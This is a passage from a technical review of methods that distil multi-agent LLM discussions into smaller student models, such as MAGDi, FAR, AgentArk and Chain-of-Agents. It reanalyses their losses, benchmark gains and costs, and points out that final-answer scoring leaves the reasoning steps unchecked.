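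| | GPT-4's student | MAGDi student | Gain in points | Gain as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 69.96% | 74.24% | 4.28 | 5.77% |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.87% | 72.56% | 5.69 | 7.84% |
| ARC-Challenge | 68.91% | 72.61% | 3.70 | 5.10% |
| GSM8K | 47.38% | 52.27% | 4.89 | 9.36% |
| MATH | 8.24% | 12.76% | 4.52 | 35.42% |

MATH accounts for more than half of the 12.70%. Without MATH, the average gains are 7.0% for the students and 6.0% for the teachers. In percentage points, the two gains are nearly equal, at 4.61 for the students (from 52.27% to 56.88%) and 4.54 for the teachers (from 74.62% to 79.16%).

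An equal gain still leaves the student 22 points behind the group. Training closed about a third of the gap between the untrained student and its teachers. On GSM8K, the student scored 52.27% and the group 92.1%. These gaps are approximate because the students answered the full test sets, while several of the teachers' scores match those in *ReConcile*, which used 100 questions per benchmark. An appendix to the MAGDi paper gives the group's average as 74.7% instead of 79.16%, apparently because three of the scores in the appendix are for the group with ChatGPT in place of GPT-4.

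The saving in computation is clearer. The student writes an average of 217 tokens per question, compared with 970 for the group. The reduction is ninefold on CommonsenseQA and about threefold on MATH. The real saving is probably larger, because a token from a 7-billion-parameter model should take much less computation than one from GPT-4.

MAGDi also made the student a better candidate for self-consistency. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues tried it with ten answers from each model:

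| Model | One answer | Vote over ten | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral-7B | 44.05% | 48.44% | 4.39 |
| Student of GPT-4 alone | 47.38% | 58.62% | 11.24 |
| MAGDi student | 52.27% | 67.42% | 15.15 |

They attribute the larger gain to variety, since a student that has learned several ways to solve a problem may spread its mistakes over more answers. They did not test voting with students from Levels 1 to 3, so it is unclear whether the variety comes from having three teachers or from the teachers' discussion. Ten answers also take about 1,400 tokens, more than twice what the teacher group writes for a GSM8K question, although the student is a much smaller model. But the reader can see how much the ten answers differ.

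### A student in two parts

The MAGDi student writes one continuous solution, whereas *SMAGDi* (Aluru, Malik and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two 3-billion-parameter models. The decomposer breaks a question into subquestions, and the solver answers them and puts together a final answer. The teachers are five copies of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, prompted to act as a lawyer, a scientist, a mathematician, an ethicist and a historian. Each persona first answers some training questions, and its accuracy on them determines its weight in the discussion and in the final vote.

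The graph resembles MAGDi's, but edges between different personas also carry these weights. Training uses MAGDi's three losses and adds a fourth to keep the two halves of the student consistent. If dᵢ and sᵢ are the vectors with which the decomposer and the solver represent example i, then over N examples

L_align = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − sᵢ‖²

The total loss gives fine-tuning and node classification a weight of 1 each, alignment 0.5, and the comparison of correct and incorrect responses 0.1. A low alignment loss means that the two models represent the same example similarly, but it does not ensure that the solver answers the decomposer's subquestions, or answers them correctly.

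Aluru and colleagues report that SMAGDi compresses a 40-billion-parameter system into a 6-billion-parameter student that keeps 88% of the larger system's accuracy. Their own results are less favourable than this suggests.

| System | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Five 8B personas in discussion | 84.2% | 76.4% |
| One 8B model, fine-tuned | 77.9% | 69.4% |
| SMAGDi student (two 3B models) | 74.6% | 66.1% |
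| MAGDi student (one 3B model) | 68.3% | 64.0% |
| One 3B model, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 62.4% |

The figure of 40 billion parameters counts the same 8-billion-parameter model five times. The personas differ only in their prompts and weights, so one copy of the model can play all five, and the student reduces the parameters held in memory only from 8 billion to 6 billion. It reduces computation more, because the group needs many responses per question. But when the 8-billion-parameter model is fine-tuned on each benchmark and answers alone, it beats the student by 3.3 points on both and needs no separate decomposition stage. Anyone with enough memory for the slightly larger model would be better off with it, at least on these two benchmarks.

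The 88% also includes the accuracy expected from guessing, which is about 50% on StrategyQA and 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. If we count only accuracy above those levels, the student keeps 72% of the group's performance on StrategyQA and 80% on MMLU.

The student does beat a single fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, by 6.7 and 3.7 points, but this comparison is also uneven. The student has twice as many parameters, and it trained on the StrategyQA data up to seven times and the MMLU data up to four times, while the single model trained on each set once. MAGDi made as many passes through the data as SMAGDi but used only one model. All the results come from a single run.

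When Zhou and colleagues adapted SMAGDi to MAGDi's graphs, it did much worse than plain fine-tuning, scoring 56.30% against 68.67% for Mistral and 54.12% against 63.03% for Qwen. In their version, an untrained copy of each small student wrote the training subquestions and answers, so their low quality may explain part of the difference.

Subquestions give a reader separate claims to check. One example question in the SMAGDi paper is whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The student's answers mention his campaign in Sindh and his fleet's departure from the mouth of the Indus, both of which a reader could look up. The last subquestion is whether Karachi was an important part of his success overall, and the student answers "True" without weighing the earlier answers. Aluru and colleagues did not measure how often the intermediate answers were correct.

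### Letting the student's mistakes guide the teaching

Zhou and colleagues keep MAGDi's graphs but drop the graph network. They object that when a student trains on every correct response, how much it studies depends on how much the teachers happened to write. Three teachers may repeat one simple solution for three rounds, while a harder question gets only one correct response and the student never masters it.

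They measure the repetition with an over-teaching rate. They first sort correct solutions into groups with the same question and the same history, which includes both the label (such as "initial" or "corrected") and the number of correct peers. For each group S, they estimate the number k_S of distinct lessons. With M correct solutions in total, after removing exact duplicates,

over-teaching rate = 1 − (Σ k_S) / M

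To estimate k_S, they represent each solution as an average of the student's word vectors, giving less weight to words that appear in many solutions. They put the similarities between the n solutions of a group in a table and compute its eigenvalues λᵢ. With pᵢ = λᵢ/n,

k_S = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), rounded to a whole number

Identical solutions count as one lesson, and n solutions with no similarity count as n. For two solutions with similarity c, the pᵢ are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2, so the pair counts as one lesson when c is above about 0.72.

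This measure compares vocabulary rather than logic. In the pens example, A's and C's first solutions have the same history and share many symbols. If they were similar enough to count as one lesson, the procedure would keep only one. Because the two are equally central, it would keep whichever comes first in the graph, which is A's sound derivation here but would be C's flawed one if C came first.

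The under-learning rate describes what the student still gets wrong after training:

under-learning rate = teachable questions the student misses / all teachable questions

A training question is teachable if at least one teacher response to it was correct. On MAGDi's graphs, the average over-teaching rate was 39% for the Mistral student and 40% for the Qwen student. Even after training on all the correct solutions, the Mistral student missed 15% of the teachable questions and the Qwen student missed 22%.

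FAR addresses the two problems in three stages, called Fold, Attempt and Revisit. In Fold, the student trains on one representative solution per lesson, with a higher learning rate when that solution replaces several. In Attempt, the student answers each teachable question once, without help. For every question it misses, a frozen copy of the student receives the question, a correct teacher solution and the student's wrong answer, and writes a new worked solution. The copy also writes new solutions for some questions the student answered correctly, where Fold left out a teacher solution that differed noticeably from the representative. In Revisit, the student trains once on the new solutions that end in the correct answer and pass format and arithmetic checks.

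The results below are averages over the four benchmarks without MATH, so they can't be compared with MAGDi's original 56.88%.

| Training on MAGDi's graphs | Mistral-7B | Qwen-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.93% | 50.31% |
| All correct solutions | 68.67% | 63.03% |
| MAGDi | 69.75% | 63.69% |
| Fold only | 69.41% | 64.10% |
| FAR | 74.29% | 66.61% |

FAR beats MAGDi by 4.54 points with Mistral and 2.92 with Qwen. Fold alone scores within half a point of MAGDi with 35 to 53% fewer solutions than the graphs contain. Much of what three strong teachers wrote over several rounds was therefore unnecessary for the student's accuracy.

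The rest of FAR's gain depends on who writes the extra solutions. When Zhou and colleagues trained the Mistral student a second time on original teacher solutions, accuracy rose only from 69.41% to 69.87%. Using solutions in the student's own words raised it to 74.29%, possibly because they are closer to what the student would write when answering alone. On-policy distillation is based on the same idea.

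The under-learning rate does not explain the gain. FAR teaches the questions that the student missed, but afterwards the Mistral student still missed 14.3% of teachable questions, compared with 14.8% after Fold and 14.4% after MAGDi. Its accuracy improved much more on new questions than on the training questions that FAR targeted, so the training must have changed something more general than its answers to those questions.

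Some answers became shorter. Zhou and colleagues report tokens per correct answer, which multiplied by accuracy gives the average response length. For the Qwen student on StrategyQA, this length fell from about 93 tokens after Fold to about 34 after FAR, while accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.3%. On GSM8K, the length stayed nearly the same. Shorter answers take less compute to generate, but a yes-or-no verdict with a sentence or two of support gives a reader little to check.

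FAR also removes the last signs of disagreement. It uses each solution's history to sort the training material but never shows it to the student. The instructions for writing new solutions exclude failed reasoning and any mention of the teachers. A reader could not have learned much about a solution's history from the original wording either. By Zhou and colleagues' measure, solutions to the same question were no further apart when their histories differed than when they matched.

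### Correct answers with unchecked steps

The MAGDi, SMAGDi and FAR experiments can show that one training method produces more correct answers than another, but none of them measures whether the student's steps are correct. The node labels and the students' test scores both depend on final answers. Aluru and colleagues write that their node loss teaches the student to recognise correct individual steps, but each node holds an agent's whole response, and the answer keys of both benchmarks contain only final answers. Zhou and colleagues say that their checks do not certify every step of a new solution, and they leave diagnosing single steps to future work.

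Their appendix uses nine test questions, chosen to make the changes easy to inspect, to show how a student's answer can fail to match its reasoning. In one, the Mistral student trained with FAR was asked for a suitable unit for the flight distance of a model airplane. It wrote that the unit was meters but then chose the option for kilometers. The scorer marked this wrong, although the explanation was right.

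In a longer example, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The correct profit is $70,000. The same student took the new value to be 1.5 times the purchase price instead of 2.5 times, and calculated a loss of $10,000. It then wrote that "the profit cannot be negative", dropped the repairs from the calculation and answered $40,000. Here the written steps let a reader see exactly where the student left out the cost of the repairs.

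In both cases, the wrong answer would at least have given someone a reason to look more closely. When the answer is right, the scoring doesn't flag errors in the reasoning. On a question about three people's pets, the untrained Qwen model received full credit for the correct total of 28, although one of its sentences gave Marcia four pets when she has six. These tests would score a student that learned to write like agent C just as highly as one that learned to write like agent A.

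## Training students with preferences and rewards

Training a student to copy texts gives it no signal that some are better than others. Other methods train it on comparisons between better and worse answers, or score answers it writes itself. How this affects our ability to check the student's reasoning depends on what the training favors, which may be a correct final answer, agreement with a group or a sound reasoning step.

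### Learning from mistakes made in the discussion

In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, the student, Mistral-7B, joins a discussion with its teachers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After each round, the procedure checks every answer against the answer key. Agents that were wrong write a reflection on their mistake, and the others write feedback for them. All the agents read the reflections and feedback before they answer again, for up to four rounds.

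Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct responses, with only the question as input. The next stage uses what the paper calls preference trees. The root of a tree is a prompt h, which contains the question and the previous round's answers, reflections and feedback. Its branches are a correct response y⁺ and an incorrect response y⁻ to that same prompt. The loss is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | h) / π_ref(y⁺ | h)] − β log[π(y⁻ | h) / π_ref(y⁻ | h)] )

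Here π is the student's probability, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the student from the end of the first stage, β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start the student and the copy are identical, so the loss is log 2 (about 0.69). If β is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the correct response by 2 and lowers that of the incorrect one by 3, the loss falls to 0.47. This is the standard loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), but including the discussion in the prompt is new.

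Each pair needs a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt, so a round in which everyone answers correctly produces no pairs. In the pens example, B corrects its mistake after reading A's solution, which leaves no wrong answer in that round to pair with the corrected one. The only pairs come from the first round, with A's or C's text preferred over B's. C's error, "3 × 12 = 35", would therefore be part of a preferred response.

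The table gives average accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH) and three subjects from MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question.

| Training material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 23.98% |
| Claude 3.5's responses alone | 35.21% |
| Correct responses from the discussion | 36.00% |
| Preference pairs as well | 38.16% |

Claude's responses alone accounted for 11.23 of the 14.18 points gained. The preference stage added 2.16 points, mostly in physics, where accuracy rose from 29.23% to 34.77%. In computer science, it gained one correct answer on a test of 205 questions, a size implied by the percentages. On MATH, accuracy fell slightly. A rerun of MAGDi on the same discussions reached 27.15%, below every single-teacher student. In the FAR experiments, which used MAGDi's original graphs, MAGDi did slightly better than plain fine-tuning.

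The student can also review its own answer in an extra step. On physics, this raised accuracy from 34.77% to 36.92%, or to 37.54% when the student acted as a teacher. Students whose training data contained no reflections or feedback reached only about 31% after the same step. The comparison omits their accuracy before the step, so they may have been weaker from the start. Readers can compare the written criticism with the answer, but the experiment did not test whether such criticisms identify real errors. Scoring only final answers can also give credit to invalid reasoning, as acknowledged in the paper.

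### Using the group's consensus as the answer key

*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without an answer key. In the main experiments, three copies of one model discuss each question without a larger teacher, and the answer they settle on becomes the label. Each agent is instructed to say why its own answer might be wrong, criticise two other solutions, and change its answer only if it can add a new step. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of the GSM8K word problems, these instructions reduced the rate at which agents adopted a wrong answer without new reasoning, from 28% to 13%.

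The procedure then stores the question, the consensus answer y* and a shortened rationale from the highest-scoring agent. The rationale keeps a step if at least two agents wrote it, or if it introduces a symbolic manipulation absent from the previous round. Neither condition tests whether the step is true, so the rationale can keep an error that two agents share or a new manipulation that is wrong.

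The student trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For a response of n tokens with final answer y, the reward is

r = 2·[y = y*] + 0.5·[correct format] + 0.5·exp(−n/120)

where each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The stored rationale does not appear in this formula, so the student can earn the full 2 points for the answer with any reasoning at all. The last term favours brevity, giving 0.36 to a response of 40 tokens and 0.09 to one of 200.

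When the group shares an error, training rewards the student for repeating it. If all three agents agreed that the boxes held 10 good pens, the student would earn 2 points for answering 10 and none for the correct answer, 31. Such errors were probably common. On the GSM-Plus test, a group of three copies of the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, was right 53.33% of the time. If the training questions were about as hard, nearly half the labels were wrong.

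Even so, the 1.5B student improved from 42.00% to 55.92%, slightly above the group. This may be because wrong answers tend to vary, so the student is seldom rewarded for matching a wrong label. That would protect less against mistakes the model makes consistently, since the student would often repeat them and be rewarded.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared training with rewards against copying and preference pairs on GSM-Plus. The table shows the change from each untrained model in percentage points.

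| Student | Copying (fine-tuning) | Preference pairs (DPO) | Rewards (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | +5.3 | +9.3 | +13.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −3.4 | +2.6 | +7.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.7 | +1.3 | +6.1 |

Copying made two of the three students worse, while GRPO improved all of them. The experiments did not include a student trained on plain majority votes, so they don't show how much the discussion improved the labels.

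Across six models, the average gain on GSM-Plus was 8.92 points, but most of the scores behind this figure match the highest test score among six training settings in the appendix. Averaged over all six settings, the gain is about 4.9 points. Some runs also collapsed on GSM8K, with Llama-3.2-3B falling from 72.55% to 2.73% and Llama-3.1-8B from 81.73% to 0.15%.

After training, the student replaces its earlier version in the group and the cycle repeats. On GSM-Plus, all four models with second-round scores in the appendix did worse than after the first round, even in their best setting. The 1.5B model fell from 55.92% to 50.12%. Srivastava and colleagues linked these drops to the student's drift from the original model, and found that less random sampling made the drops smaller.

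### Rewarding single steps

A final-answer reward can't distinguish agent A's solution from agent C's, but a process reward model, which scores individual steps, could in principle. In *AgentArk*, Luo and colleagues use one to train students on discussions among five copies of a single model, usually Qwen3-32B. The discussions last up to three rounds, and a sixth agent summarises the final answer.

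Luo and colleagues say they prioritise traces in which an agent makes an error and recovers after criticism. Such traces could teach a student to check its work, but the selection procedure in their appendix does not test for recovery. A separate 72-billion-parameter model checks each final answer without considering the reasoning, then picks correct solutions that differ in structure. The published counts are also odd for a filtered dataset, because every dataset and teacher has six traces per question, which matches the five agents plus the summariser. Either the counts describe the data before filtering, or the filter removed almost nothing.

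The paper compares three ways of using the traces. The simplest trains the student to copy a correct trace and its answer, as in chain-of-thought distillation. Another trains the student to copy up to three structurally different solutions to each question. The third, process-aware distillation, trains a process reward model and then uses its scores to train the student.

The reward model starts as a copy of the student. At first only its last layer and a new scoring layer learn, and then the whole model does. For a favoured step s⁺ and competing steps from other agents' traces, the loss is

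L_PRM = −log( exp(σ(R(s⁺))/τ) / Σ exp(σ(R(s))/τ) ), with the sum over s⁺ and its competitors

where R(s) is the raw score of step s, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the steps. Luo and colleagues design this loss to favour steps that are more consistent with the group's consensus. In the pens example, that would favour "3 × 12 = 36", which two agents wrote, over "3 × 12 = 35". If two agents had written 35, the reward model could have learned the opposite.

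For each question, the student then writes G responses, and GRPO maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ) − β KL(student ‖ reference)

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here Rᵢ combines the step scores of response i, and ρᵢ is the student's current probability of writing the response divided by its probability before the update. Clipping limits the benefit of a large change in a single update, and the KL term keeps the student close to a fixed reference model. Four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every step in a response gets the same advantage, so a false step in a response that otherwise scores well becomes more likely along with the true ones. The objective has no separate reward for a correct final answer.

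Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.8% over the untrained students, with average gains of 4–6% when the test matched the training data and 1–3% when it didn't. The appendix tables show smaller gains. These tables cover five students, three teachers and four training sets, with tests on GSM8K and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table below averages the change from each untrained student, in percentage points.

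| Student | Copying traces | Copying varied traces | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.1 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-7B | +5.8 | +5.9 | +2.9 |
| Llama3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.8 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The average gain over all 360 results is 1.3 points, and Gemma-7B accounts for about three quarters of the total. The other four students gained an average of 0.4 points. Step rewards were the most reliable, since none of their 120 results fell below the untrained student's score. But training an 8-billion-parameter student with them took about 20 hours on eight processors, while copying traces took six hours on one.

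The largest gains from step rewards may come from something more general than better mathematical reasoning, such as how the student lays out its answers. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, Gemma-7B rose from 51.10% to 63.07% on GSM8K after training on GSM8K discussions. Training on medical questions instead raised it to 63.37%. On the medical test, three of the five students did better after fine-tuning on the correct answers without traces than after any form of distillation from discussions.

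Increasing the number of agents from five to 10 or 20 helped only the larger student. The 8B student improved modestly, with diminishing returns, while the 0.6B student did not improve further and sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues think the smaller student can't absorb longer and more varied traces.

They also conclude that the reward model's size matters more than the student's, but their comparison contradicts this. Replacing a 0.6B reward model with an 8B one changed average accuracy by −0.07 to +0.14 points, depending on the student. Replacing the 0.6B student with the 8B one raised GSM8K accuracy from about 43% to 89%.

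The student's accuracy doesn't seem to depend much on how the teachers interact either. With Qwen3-32B teaching Qwen3-8B, replacing discussion with AgentVerse, a protocol for coordinating agents, or with self-consistency, which involves no exchange, changed accuracy by less than half a point. Discussion with step rewards added 0.88 points on GSM8K, but students that copied discussion traces did worse there than students that copied AgentVerse traces. A mixed group of five different models improved Qwen3-1.7B by about half a point and Gemma-7B by two to three points.

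### Teachers that discuss before they score

*MAD-OPD* finds a larger benefit from discussion, using on-policy distillation. Its two teachers discuss the question first, and then score the student's text with the transcript in view. For a question x, a transcript H and a student response y, the loss is

L = average over positions t of Σₖ wₖ D( teacher k's next-token probabilities after x, H and y₁…yₜ₋₁ ‖ student's after x and y₁…yₜ₋₁ )

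D measures the difference between the distributions, and the weights wₖ depend on each teacher's stated confidence after the discussion. The weighting is mild, since a teacher with a stated confidence of 100% gets a weight of 0.73 even if the other teacher's is zero.

The choice of D depends on the task. For tool use, *MAD-OPD* uses a measure that limits how much one token can change the student, so a token to which the teachers assign almost no probability can't dominate the update. For programming, it uses a measure that pushes the student towards a single coherent solution, because a blend of two correct programs may not work.

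The experiments cover six combinations of teachers and students, all from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Averaged over these, accuracy on three tool-use and two programming benchmarks was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2% |
| The stronger teacher alone | 33.9% |
| Both teachers, no discussion | 33.6% |
| Both teachers, with discussion | 36.0% |

Adding a second teacher did not help until the teachers discussed the question. Part of the benefit may come from seeing worked solutions before scoring. But two rounds of discussion did better than one, and in a single round the teachers only write solutions without replying to each other, which suggests that the replies also help. Three rounds did worse than two, which the paper attributes to overly long prompts.

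A student with 4 billion parameters, taught by models with 14 and 8 billion, also beat the larger teacher by 4.26 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The method requires the teachers' token probabilities and a vocabulary shared by the teachers and the student, which excludes most proprietary models.

The student's training doesn't include the transcript. If one teacher finds a flaw in the other's program, the student may learn to avoid that flaw, but the training doesn't require it to mention the objection. A user can still test the student's program.

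### Small agents that keep talking

The other way to reduce the computation a group of agents needs is to make the agents small and keep the exchange between them. *MADA-RL* and *MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both do this, but they train the agents differently and use different kinds of cross-checking.

*MADA-RL* starts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from one teacher, DeepSeek-R1. It trains three copies as generators, which answer a question separately, and three as critics, which read all three solutions before answering. Each copy has its own small set of trainable weights, 110 million in total. The training uses correct answers and reinforcement learning, with no further teacher.

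A critic's reward R is 2 for a correct answer, plus a length term between −0.5 and 0.5 that favours short correct answers. The update uses

A = R − 2 × (share of generators that were right)

Without the length term, a critic gets 1.33 for a right answer when only one of the three generators was right. When all three were right, it gets 0 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. This is meant to reward critics for correcting the group. However, the subtracted term is the same for every answer a critic samples for a given question, so it doesn't change which of those answers earns more. In the basic theory of this kind of training, subtracting such a term leaves the average update unchanged. This may explain why removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

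On five mathematics benchmarks, the trained group averaged 41.9%, compared with 39.9% for six untrained copies in the same roles. One untrained copy answering alone scored 36.1%, so the exchange between copies added 3.8 points and training added another 2.0. A trained generator alone scored only 36.7%, so most of the improvement disappears if a user runs just one agent. Two other versions of the same base model, trained on more data and with all their weights updated, scored higher in the same six roles, at 43.1% and 44.3%.

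A user gets three solutions and three revised answers, and can see where they differ. The reported accuracy is the average of the three critics, so the user still has to choose among their answers. Critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for untrained critics. If these are shares of all questions, the critics must also have changed many correct answers to wrong ones, since their accuracy was only 5.2 points above the generators'. The group generates an average of 33,818 tokens per question, roughly ten times as many as a single response. The paper's stated limitations include not testing whether a vote or a stronger single model would do better with the same computation.

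*MAS-OPD* gives its two agents different ways of working. In programming, a coder writes a program and a tester writes a test for it. In mathematics, a reasoner works out the answer in words while a tool user writes a program to compute it. The system runs the program and reports any disagreement to both agents, which then revise their work. They stop when they agree or after four turns.

Both agents start from the same small Qwen3 model but have separate weights, and a single teacher, Qwen3-14B, scores their tokens. Because a general teacher could make both agents alike, Zhong and colleagues also compare its scores under the two roles. For a token that the coder wrote, the training signal is

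A = log(p_coder / p_student) + λ log(p_coder / p_tester)

where p_coder and p_tester are the teacher's probabilities for the token when it plays each role, p_student is the student's own probability, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. If the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the first term is 0.69 and the comparison is 1.39, so the token gets extra reinforcement as typical of a coder. The agents did specialise, since the trained pair lost accuracy when they exchanged roles.

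During training, the teacher also receives an automatic checker's verdict on which agent was wrong in earlier turns. The students don't get this verdict and have to learn when to keep their output and when to defer to the other agent. In the untrained pair, the most common failure was abandoning a correct output. Training reduced this by more than half, after which keeping a wrong output was the more common failure. Access to the checker's information reduced both.

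The averages below cover three programming and three mathematics benchmarks.

| System | 1.7B models | 4B models |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained agent, one answer | 10.5% | 24.1% |
| One untrained agent revising its own answer | 6.6% | 17.9% |
| Untrained pair | 15.4% | 29.2% |
| Pair trained by reinforcement learning (best average) | 18.8% | 34.5% |
| *MAS-OPD* pair | 21.8% | 37.3% |

An agent that revised alone got worse, but a pair with different roles did better than one agent even without training. The 4B pair beat the teacher, which averaged 31.9%, on all six benchmarks. However, the teacher gave one answer without running code, while the pair had several turns and could use the results of its programs. Zhong and colleagues did not train a single student with on-policy distillation, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy a user would lose by replacing the trained pair with one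 distilled model.

This pair's output is easier to check than that of *MADA-RL*'s critics, because a reader can rerun the program and the test, or compare an answer derived in words with one that a computer calculated. Agreement between the agents is still weak evidence of a correct answer, because both learned from the same teacher and can misread a question in the same way. On programming problems, the trained 1.7B pair usually agreed well before the fourth turn, but its programs passed the official tests for at most 28% of the problems in any benchmark. This suggests that many programs passed the tester's test and were still wrong.

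Two agents with four turns each can write up to eight responses, or about 33,000 tokens at the paper's limit of 4,096 tokens per response. That maximum is close to *MADA-RL*'s average, and pairs that agree early use fewer tokens. *MADA-RL* suggests distilling the exchange into one model to reduce the delay. This would also remove the separate solutions that a reader can compare.

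## Training students on tool-using pipelines and specialist teachers

When agents divide a task, their record may contain a plan, several searches and a program but only one final answer, whereas agents that all answer the same question each leave an answer. Part of this record is tool output, which a reader can check without trusting the student by looking up a search result or rerunning a program. A student that uses tools therefore gives the reader more to check than one that only writes out its reasoning, though it can still search for the wrong thing or misread what it finds.

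### One model in every role

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Agents*, trained single models to do the work of OAgents, an open-source system whose agents plan, search the web, read pages and run code. As OAgents worked on a task, the researchers recorded which agent was active, the reasoning up to that point and the result of each action. They then joined these records into one sequence, with tags marking each part as a plan, a thought, a tool call, a tool's result, a reflection or an answer. The student learns to write the tags too, so it can change roles by opening a new tag.

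For a question q and a recorded sequence τ, the loss is

L = −Σ log P_student(τₜ | q, τ₁…τₜ₋₁), summed over every position t that a tool did not write

The student reads the tools' results but doesn't learn to write them. Otherwise, training would reward it for inventing search results.

A four-stage filter selects the runs. It first removes those with fewer than five interactions between agents and tools, then those with wrong answers, redundant tool inputs or ignored instructions. It reduces the share of runs without reflection in the search data and removes them entirely from the mathematics and programming data. In the search data, it also gives extra weight to runs in which a checking agent first scored the answer low and further work then produced the correct one.

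This left 16,433 runs for training search agents, of which 8,826 were on ordinary factual questions and 7,607 on harder web tasks. The runs on factual questions average 4.35 interactions, which is inconsistent with a filter described as removing every run with fewer than five. A separate set for mathematics and programming contains 59,929 runs according to a table and about 47,000 according to the text.

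The preference for corrected runs keeps the mistakes that an answer filter would remove from a discussion. A run in *Chain-of-Agents* contains the mistake and its correction in one sequence, so with the pens problem a student could learn to write B's first answer of 10, check it and change it to 31. But this check is less independent than one by a separate agent, because the student's earlier reasoning is still in its context.

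After copying these runs, the student makes its own attempts with real tools and trains by reinforcement learning. On web tasks, it earns a reward of 1 if a judge model accepts the final answer and 0 if not. On mathematics and programming tasks, it must also write its code calls in the right format. For the harder web tasks, the training set excludes questions that a 72-billion-parameter model answered without tools in more than 30% of 32 attempts, so that searching is useful. However, the reward does not depend on the content of the searches, reflections or checks.

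The table compares the 32-billion-parameter student with OAgents running on GPT-4.1. GAIA consists of practical assistant tasks, BrowseComp of questions about facts that are hard to find online, and HLE of expert academic questions.

| System | GAIA | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAgents with GPT-4.1 | 58.3% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| Student after copying | 50.5% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| Student after reinforcement learning | 55.3% | 11.1% | 18.0% |

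The final gap on GAIA is three of 103 questions. On ten GAIA questions, the student used an average of 24,047 tokens per completed task, compared with 156,400 for OAgents. Reinforcement learning mattered more in mathematics, where it raised the student's average on five benchmarks from 60.0% to 78.0%. Three other students built on the same base model scored between 35.0% and 46.6% on GAIA after copying alone. They trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the student gained from having several agents as its teacher.

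When the *Chain-of-Agents* student tried each GAIA task three times, at least one attempt was right on 69.9% of tasks. A 72-billion-parameter judge that chose among the three attempts was right on only 57.3%, two points better than a single attempt. It therefore missed an available correct answer on about 13% of tasks. People with time to follow the links might do better. The paper reports answers and costs, but not how well the runs support their conclusions.

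### A structured record in place of a transcript

A student that copies a proprietary model's text also copies its phrasing, formatting and length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Proprietary to Open-Source* that this interferes with learning to search. They propose Multi-Agent Protocol Distillation, which turns each search by a group of agents into a short record in JSON, a text format with named fields.

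The agents all run on one proprietary model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiments. One splits the question into up to four subquestions, and others search a copy of Wikipedia and summarise what they find. If the group's answer doesn't match the answer key, a repair agent sees the correct answer, works out what went wrong and can order more searches. A final agent writes the record:

| Field | Content |
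|---|---|
| Task type | Whether the question needs one fact, several linked facts, a comparison or something else |
| Reasoning plan | Steps in order, with no mention of what the search later found |
| Grounding facts | Sentences copied word for word from the retrieved pages |
| Partial findings | What the agents established if they did not reach the correct answer |
| Answer | The answer, or a blank, and whether the facts support it |

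One question asks which culture was "cultivated" in the area of two archaeological sites, Duncan Farm and Golden Eagle. The expected answer is "Hopewell tradition". The agents found passages linking both sites to the Hopewell, but arrived at "Havana Hopewell culture", which is not an exact match. The record therefore contains a blank answer and an explicit explanation of what the teacher was still unsure about, which few other kinds of training material include.

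Automatic checks confirm that the record has the right format, that any answer matches the key, that the plan doesn't reveal the answer, and that every quoted fact appears in the retrieved text. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, 25,584 of 25,600 records passed, at a total cost of about $1,454. The quotation check catches invented evidence but doesn't test whether a genuine quotation supports the answer.

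The student never copies the record. Instead, the same model plays both teacher and student. The student writes a response y to a question x, and at each position t the loss compares its next-token probabilities with those it would give if it could also read the record z:

L = KL( P(next token | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(next token | x, z, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and training updates the model only through the distribution it produces without the record. If the record's plan begins with a search for Duncan Farm, the model will probably favour that search when it can read the plan, and training makes it more likely to run the same search without the plan. The full objective adds 0.05 times this loss to a GRPO loss that rewards exact matches with the answer key. At inference, the student gets only the question and the results of its own searches.

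The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 28.8% |
| Rewards alone (GRPO) | 31.6% | 37.4% |
| Rewards and free text from one proprietary agent | 30.1% | 37.3% |
| Rewards and free text from several agents | 29.2% | 36.1% |
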